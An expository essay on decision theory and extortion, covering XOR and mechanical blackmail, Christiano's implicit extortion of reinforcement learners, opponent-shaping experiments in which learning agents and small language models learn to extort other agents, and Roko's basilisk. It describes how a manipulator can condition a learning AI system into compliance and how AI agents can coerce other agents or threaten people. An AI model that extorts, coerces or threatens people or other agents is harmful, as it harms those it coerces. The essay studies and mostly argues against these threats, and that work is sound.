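Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) presents a case against EDT that has no such predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red 90% of the time if he is going to be tortured and 10% of the time if he isn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round, and he knows that he will choose the same way each time he sees red. If he doesn't pay,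 a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, some red lights are uninformative, so the chance is lower, at about 87% in one version of the case. EDT therefore recommends paying, although this only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the same charge against EDT, but less strongly. They concede that a ratification requirement would probably change what EDT recommends in John's case, but they reject such requirements for sometimes ruling out every available act.

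### Do payers end up richer?

Among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A defender of EDT can point to this difference, but it exists only because the predictor chooses recipients differently in the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with ten infested houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 990 payers whose houses are sound and to the ten refusers whose houses are infested. When people who get no letter are included, the payers lose $10.99 million in total and the refusers lose $10 million.

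Another defence is to apply EDT to policies before any letter arrives. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories as evidential, causal or functional, and also as "updateful" or "updateless". An updateful agent judges acts in the light of what she has observed, while an updateless agent, as in UDT, judges policies as if she had observed nothing yet. Ordinary EDT maximises E[*U* | act, observation], the expected utility given the act and the observation, and updateless EDT maximises E[*U* | policy].

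An updateless EDT owner compares $10,990 with $10,000 and refuses. Refusing is the right answer, but updateless EDT gives up ordinary EDT's rule that an agent should act on everything she has learned. It has an advantage over FDT because it doesn't need an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, which nobody has satisfactorily provided. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

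Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" in LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, and he is right that the letter isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't put the termites in the house and won't do anything if the owner refuses to pay. For an owner who refuses, the letter is a free warning about a real infestation. Being known as a payer is still costly, since the predictor can write to every EDT owner in town who has $1,000 and no termites. But CDT agents, who give in to ordinary blackmail, easily refuse him. The problem mainly tests whether an agent mistakes evidence about the world for influence over the world.

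### Mechanical blackmail

Mechanical blackmail involves a real threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's early version, a researcher can release a virus that will crash the market unless the agent pays him within a day. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the virus with a secret that incriminates both the blackmailer and his target. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish the secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it. He predicts her perfectly, and he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she will pay on getting his demand.

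This setup removes the doubt about whether a blackmailer will carry out his threat. CDT and EDT agents who receive the demand both see a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so they pay. The blackmailer foresees this, so he runs the program. Either agent would have paid beforehand to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand. She reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "pay" in this situation, the blackmailer will foresee it, run the program and get $1,000 from her, whereas if it outputs "refuse", he will foresee that and leave her alone. She prefers to be left alone, so she refuses, and a perfect predictor therefore never sends her the demand.

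If the blackmailer can err, an agent who would refuse to pay may be threatened anyway. Suppose he always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens refusers with probability *e*. Refusing then costs $1,000,000*e* on average, while paying costs $1,000, so the two are equal when *e* is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that refusing costs $900 at an error rate of 0.09%, so their FDT agent refuses. They also say that she pays at 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

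In general, she refuses if the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the damage. A blackmailer who threatens everybody, regardless of his predictions, has an error rate of 100%. She pays him, at least if he didn't adopt that habit to get money from people like her. Her refusal in mechanical blackmail therefore depends on the blackmailer acting on his predictions. It doesn't show what she should do about a Baron who has already bound himself to threaten her whatever he predicts.

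MacDermott and colleagues' scheme helps explain why the two problems give different results. Assuming accurate predictors, their formulas give the following answers for the two problems.

| Theory | Termite letter | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateful FDT | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
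| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent can refuse to pay when she gets the termite letter either by ignoring mere correlations or by judging policies as if it had not yet arrived. Only the second approach protects her from mechanical blackmail. An agent who takes it as given that the program is running will pay to stop it, even if she knows that the blackmailer's prediction depended on her decision procedure.

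### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks she should treat it as settled. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants a single $1 payment to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may be less likely to be blackmailed, but "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for you, because you are already being blackmailed.

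A commenter objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the rule above, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the agents who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could still be just reliable enough for FDT to recommend ruin over losing a dollar. That is correct, though few real blackmailers could be nearly that reliable.

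Schwarz accepts that it can be good to be the sort of person who refuses, and that an engineer building a purely selfish agent for a world like ours might do well to make it follow FDT. But he denies that an act is rational just because it comes from a good disposition. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse, and he thinks comparing these two groups is at least as reasonable as comparing whole lifetimes.

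This argument resembles the one that people who pay after getting the termite letter end up richer, but a causal decision theorist can accept this argument and reject the termite one. She compares agents who share all the circumstances they can't causally affect. Homeowners do better if they refuse to pay, whether or not they have termites, but people against whom the program is already running do better if they pay. An FDT agent makes a different comparison in mechanical blackmail because she treats whether the program is running as depending on her decision.

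One reply to Schwarz, which another commenter relayed from LessWrong, is that "you" in the story may not be the real you. To predict what you will do, the blackmailer has to imagine you receiving his demand. If you refuse, you are probably only the person he is imagining, and your refusal keeps him from sending the real demand. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Soares makes a related point without doubting that the agent exists. If the predictor is perfect, it is contradictory for an agent to receive the demand and refuse, and MIRI holds that a decision theory is meant to make bad outcomes contradictory in this way. This is persuasive for a perfect predictor, but Schwarz's blackmailer sometimes errs, so a real agent who refuses may be ruined.

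Schwarz also suggests making a CDT agent so proud that she would rather be exposed than give in. She would then refuse, and blackmailers who know this would leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, she would have to dislike giving in as much as losing another $999,000. The commenter who raised the small-demand objection complained that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for reaching them. Her pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of how they will respond. She would lose the full million, while an FDT agent would pay him.

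### What makes a problem fair?

Schwarz admits that he can't prove his view of the $1 case from neutral premises, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs either. Their main argument is that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they have been able to think of. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. This rules out a predictor who punishes people for following CDT, but allows one who rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it.

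Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of a fair problem. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, and agents with other theories may win, even though the punishment depends only on how each agent acts. Intuitively, the fair comparison would test a CDT agent against a copy of a CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

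Schwarz argues that the criterion also favours FDT from the start. A causal decision theorist says that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, and so doesn't depend only on her behaviour. The same dispute arises over mechanical blackmail. If the problem begins before the blackmailer makes his prediction, everything that happens depends on how the target would respond to his demand. If it begins when she receives the demand, the program is already running and she can't change that. Calling the problem fair therefore presupposes an answer to whether she should still take into account that he might not have threatened her.

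Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* uses a variant called Newcomb's Revenge as its test case. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, while those who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this is no less fair than the original, since each problem rewards a disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases because the agent is penalized for what she would do in a different problem.

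That distinction doesn't tell an agent which disposition will serve her better, because that depends on which problems she is likely to face. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people often decide whether to trust others by judging their character, much as Newcomb's predictor does, and that vengeful demons are rare. This seems right for threats too, since blackmailers have a reason to look for people who will pay, but hardly anyone has a reason to harm a person because she would refuse to pay some other blackmailer.

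## Extortion without a stated threat

An extortionist doesn't have to announce a demand. In *Implicit Extortion*, Christiano describes a manipulator who punishes his target whenever it fails to do what he wants. A target that learns from experience comes to associate refusing with bad outcomes and starts to comply, perhaps without ever noticing that someone is causing them.

Christiano mainly considers targets that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring higher rewards. To discover better actions, it must sometimes try something other than what has worked best so far. The fraction of the time it does this is its exploration rate.

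### What the punishment costs

Suppose a manipulator asks such a program for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever it doesn't pay. Each attack costs him $500 and the program $150. Once the program has learned that refusing is worse than paying, it refuses only when it is exploring. If its exploration rate is 10%, ten requests bring him nine payments and one refusal. He collects $900, spends $500 on the attack and keeps $400, while the program loses $1,050. Christiano chose 10% to be conservative. An agent making complex decisions would have to explore less often, which would make the scheme more profitable.

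Christiano's general condition uses two ratios. Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains when the target complies, divided by what complying costs the target. Destructive efficiency is what the punishment costs the target, divided by what it costs the manipulator. Christiano says the manipulator can profit whenever their product exceeds the exploration rate. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 0.3, so their product is 0.3, well above the exploration rate of 0.1.

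This is an approximation for small exploration rates. Let *P* be the payment efficiency, *D* the destructive efficiency, *ε* the exploration rate and *c* the cost of complying. The manipulator needs the punishment to cost the target only slightly more than *c*. On an average request he gains (1 − *ε*)*Pc* and spends *εc*/*D*, so he profits if *PD* is greater than *ε*/(1 − *ε*). At an exploration rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.111 instead of 0.1, which hardly matters. But if *PD* is 0.3, extortion is profitable at exploration rates up to 30% under the approximate condition and only up to about 23% under the exact one. If every attack must cost $500, as in the example, extortion is profitable only if the target refuses fewer than one request in six.

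A target that refused one request in five would therefore make this manipulator lose money, much as the Countess could deter the Baron by refusing slightly more than one time in eleven. But designers don't choose a learning program's exploration rate to deter extortion, and they usually want it low.

Before the program has learned to pay, the manipulator has to punish it almost every time, which may be too expensive. Christiano points out that the manipulator can start with rewards instead. He might send the program $20 every time it sends him $10. Once it does this regularly, he gradually lowers his payment towards $10, leaving it a small profit so that the habit grows stronger. When it pays consistently, he raises the penalty for not paying and withdraws the rest of the reward. The program compares the results of paying and not paying, and whether paying earns a reward or avoids a punishment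 doesn't affect the comparison.

### Why a better decision theory isn't enough

Complying with extortion makes it worthwhile, so an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) can refuse implicit extortion just as it refuses an open threat. But first it has to recognise the extortion. This is easy when somebody asks for $100 every day. It is harder when a manipulator runs a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product, because the company sees only that every change makes people angry. The anger may instead come from customers who really dislike change, in which case the company should make fewer changes.

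If manipulators target those who have paid before, an agent with enough foresight has a reason not to pay, even if it follows causal decision theory (CDT), because paying will cause more extortion later. A reinforcement learner can't easily learn this, because the harm from a reputation for paying arrives long after the learner has adjusted its behaviour.

Learners that plan using a model of the world are vulnerable too, because the model will include the fact that refusing leads to trouble, so they will plan to comply. Christiano traces the problem to learning that one thing causes another and acting on it without understanding why. Agents can hardly avoid doing this, since they can learn about many processes by experiment that they can't explain. People do it too, and he imagines a social network that subtly gives users less social feedback if they don't visit often enough. Doctors even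 do something like implicit extortion to bacteria. When some bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another, an effort they couldn't sustain if resistance were common.

A commenter thought the problem was that simple learners don't distinguish agents from the rest of their environment, so they treat a boy who throws water balloons like a cloud that drops rain. Christiano doubted that "agent" is a fundamental category. Another commenter replied that people find concepts like "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and that functional decision theory (FDT) may be impossible to compute without them except in toy problems. That seems right, but these concepts could help the company in the smear campaign only after it detected the manipulator.

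Christiano therefore sees no general remedy. He recommends working out case by case who might manipulate an agent, what they want and what leverage they have. He doesn't consider implicit extortion an existential risk. He argues that it wastes resources, but that every agent can practise it, so it doesn't obviously give some agents more influence than others.

A commenter objected that practising implicit extortion probably requires the same long-term planning as avoiding it. If we can align AI systems with human values only by building them as short-sighted learners, while other AI systems can plan further ahead, influence would shift towards those other systems. Christiano agreed to weaken his claim from "should wash out" to "doesn't seem to have a big effect". He still thought it more important that implicit extortion creates new opportunities for conflict.

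### Experiments with learning agents

Research on "opponent shaping", in which one learning agent steers what another learns, offers some evidence on this disagreement. Most of the experiments use the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but they both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found fixed strategies, which game theorists call extortionate, that tie the players' scores together so that any gain for the opponent brings a larger gain for the player using the strategy. An opponent that cares only about its own score does best to cooperate, even on these unequal terms.

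*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presented the first learning algorithm that discovered extortion of this kind. One of its opponents was a naive learner, which treats the other player's strategy as fixed and keeps adjusting its own to score more. Each player scored −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. The trained agent, called the shaper, averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. The shaper began with tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, until the learner was cooperating enough. Then it alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. Christiano's manipulator also starts by making compliance pleasant. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against naive learners again arrived at policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

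Language models can do this too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, against each other in games of 20 rounds. One copy updated after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play affected what its opponent learned. Each player got 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Two ordinary learners ended up with 1 each per round, while the shaper got 3.96 and its opponent got 0.10.

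The opponent did worse than a victim of extortion. An extorted target complies because refusing would leave it worse off, but this learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. It hadn't yet adapted to what the shaper was doing. The result supports the commenter who worried about short-sighted learners, since both players began as the same model and the one trained over a longer period got nearly all of the payoff. The shaper also saw a running tally of earlier results, but an ordinary learner given a tally of the current game still ended up in mutual defection.

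In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in Christiano's story, a player loses nothing in the round itself by punishing, because defecting always scores more. Chicken is a closer match. Garcia Segura and colleagues set the payoff for a crash at −5 for each driver, and the shaper still won, averaging 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. Early in training it began swerving much less often, which forced its opponent to learn to swerve. These experiments used one small model that chose between two moves and couldn't talk to its opponent, so they don't show how larger models would fare when they can negotiate.

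Lu and colleagues' shaper had access to its opponent's whole strategy, which is rarely true of a real manipulator. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage. Its algorithm uses only its own payoffs and what happens in its own games. After 50 matches, the algorithm was cooperating in 16.4% of rounds, while a naive learner facing it cooperated in 92.9%. When the algorithm played its final strategy unchanged from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The algorithm was therefore getting cooperation by changing its strategy as the learner changed.

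A target can be vulnerable to extortion even after its training has ended. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026) trained a model against many random opponents until it could work out what kind of opponent it had during a game and adapt. They then froze it and trained a second model against it. The second model learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted within each game. Language models also adapt to what they read without further training, so they may have the same weakness.

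When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Lee and colleagues' algorithm also learned to cooperate with copies of itself, cooperating in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, in a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −100, Lu and colleagues report that two copies of LOLA, an older shaping algorithm, averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve. Lee and colleagues' algorithm also mostly crashed in Chicken when it met two earlier shapers, because neither side would yield. These crashes look like commitment races between agents that have learned to commit without being told to.

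Some evidence suggests that training can protect a target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that a language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was too cooperative. It couldn't exploit a model trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent favour its opponent's interests when the agent has been doing well and oppose them when it has been doing badly. This resembles the vindictiveness that Christiano thinks helps protect people from manipulation. But the attacker was a greedy learner and the defender had stopped learning, so the test doesn't show that the method would protect a model that is still learning while it plays against a shaper.

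### Roko's basilisk

In an acausal threat, the two parties can't communicate and can only reason about what the other would do. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. In this scenario, an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might punish people who knew it could exist and didn't help to create it. It would do this to give people a reason to help before it existed.

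The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Roko's Basilisk* explains the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both follow updateless decision theory (UDT) or Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory. They know each other's source code, and Bob can seemingly blackmail Alice even though he lives later than she does. Roko used Yudkowsky's decision theory to criticise Yudkowsky's proposed goal for an ideal AI, which was roughly to do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

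Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk from LessWrong for several years, under a policy against spreading ideas that might harm the people who learn of them. Other users didn't generally accept Roko's argument, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, but the ban helped give the impression that they did. Yudkowsky later called his removal of the post "a huge mistake".

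The threat works only if the AI and the person can each model the other well enough and the AI's policy depends on how people respond to it. Carrying out the punishment must also serve the AI's goals, and opposing demands from other possible agents must not cancel out the AI's demand.

A future AI might learn a lot about people from the records they leave, but people know almost nothing about it. The target in mechanical blackmail knows the blackmailer's rule because it is given in the problem, but nobody can tell her the rule of an AI that doesn't exist. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, quotes a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to be. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining an AI is very different from simulating it in enough detail to make a specific deal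 with it, which might take a brain the size of a planet. Andrew Critch, also quoted there, thinks that agents would use short proofs about each other instead of expensive simulations. This could help two AI systems that can read each other's code, but a person can't prove much about a program that nobody has written.

A questioner in the LessWrong thread *Is acausal extortion possible* suggested that the blackmailer could run many simulations of its target, so that she couldn't rule out being in one. That might make the punishment feel more immediate, but she still wouldn't know which blackmailer was running the simulations or what it wanted from her.

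The AI's policy must depend on whether people help, because otherwise they can't avoid the punishment by helping. But if the AI punishes people only to influence them, it has no reason to punish anyone whose decision its policy couldn't affect. That includes people who can't predict the policy and people who would refuse anyway.

Carrying out the punishment is also hard to justify once the AI exists, because people have already helped or not, and torturing them uses resources without changing that. Yudkowsky notes that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. To rule out a bluff, people would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI makes decisions. The AI can't show them that it has bound itself, as the Baron could show the Countess, because they make their choice before it is built.

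A reader of Raemon's post asked why the AI would need certainty, since punishing people might be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more likely to help. A policy of punishing that raises the chance of help by *d* is indeed worthwhile when *d* times the value of the help exceeds what the AI loses by punishing. But people's fear contributes to *d* only if they would have been less afraid had the AI's real policy been different. If nobody can distinguish an AI that will punish from one that won't, *d* is zero. It could even be negative, because people who expect a design to torture them have a reason not to build it. Yudkowsky has said that in that case he would "just build a different AI instead".

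One possible AI might punish people for failing to help it, while another might punish them for helping the first. If a person has no idea which is more likely, the two threats cancel. A participant in a LessWrong discussion replied that we can't predict a chess program's exact moves, but we can expect it to give up a pawn rather than its queen. Similarly, some demands from an AI may be more likely than others. Critics asked why anyone should trust such guesses about a superintelligence, and one added that giving in to the agents most eager to extort would encourage others to make competing threats. The chess example shows that the threats are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a small imbalance gives a person only a weak reason to comply, and no reason if the AI gains nothing by punishing.

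One commenter identified a more ordinary worry behind the popular version: somebody else might build the AI, so each person helps for fear of being left out. That would be a prisoner's dilemma among the builders. But they would first have to agree on this menacing AI out of all those they could build, which would be difficult even if they wanted to.

### Does LDT create the problem?

People often blame LDT for the basilisk, and it does supply part of the argument. A CDT AI would have no reason to punish anyone for a decision made before it existed. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, acknowledges that some other decision theories allow an agent to carry out acausal threats, by the same reasoning that lets it cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that an agent following such a theory isn't necessarily vulnerable to blackmail.

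A person who follows CDT would still help the AI if she believed that it punished people who refused, however, because her refusal would cause the later punishment. An LDT agent would refuse, as an FDT agent does in mechanical blackmail, because an AI that can predict her refusal gains nothing by threatening her. A wiki article also titled *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that under his theories "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". As with the Baron and the Countess, the AI might still commit to punishing people because it wrongly expects them to give in. But the basilisk also works only if people predict the AI's policy correctly, and the case against it is much stronger on that point.

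Yudkowsky deliberately leaves his public case incomplete, saying he knows of other obstacles but won't describe them in case somebody finds a way around them. This is unsatisfying for anyone who is already frightened. Raemon reports that a new user with such fears writes to LessWrong about once a month. More explanation seldom reassures them, because they go on to worry about cases it didn't cover. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the fear persists, a therapist. Some commenters disliked advice to move on that didn't answer the argument itself.

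The main remaining dispute is about what happens once advanced AI exists. One commenter under Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about the period after people have built such systems. The argument from human ignorance would then no longer apply, and the commenter doubted that people would soon solve the philosophical problems without help from a superintelligence. Critch is more hopeful, because he expects that an agent reasoning about distant civilisations would have to deal with a whole society of them, which could agree on norms and refuse to trade with members that break them. If most members refused to give in to extortion, threats would rarely benefit those who made them. Raemon finds this view useful but doesn't think it settles the matter. Two AI systems that could model each other accurately would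 still face the Baron and the Countess's problem, in which each side benefits from committing first.
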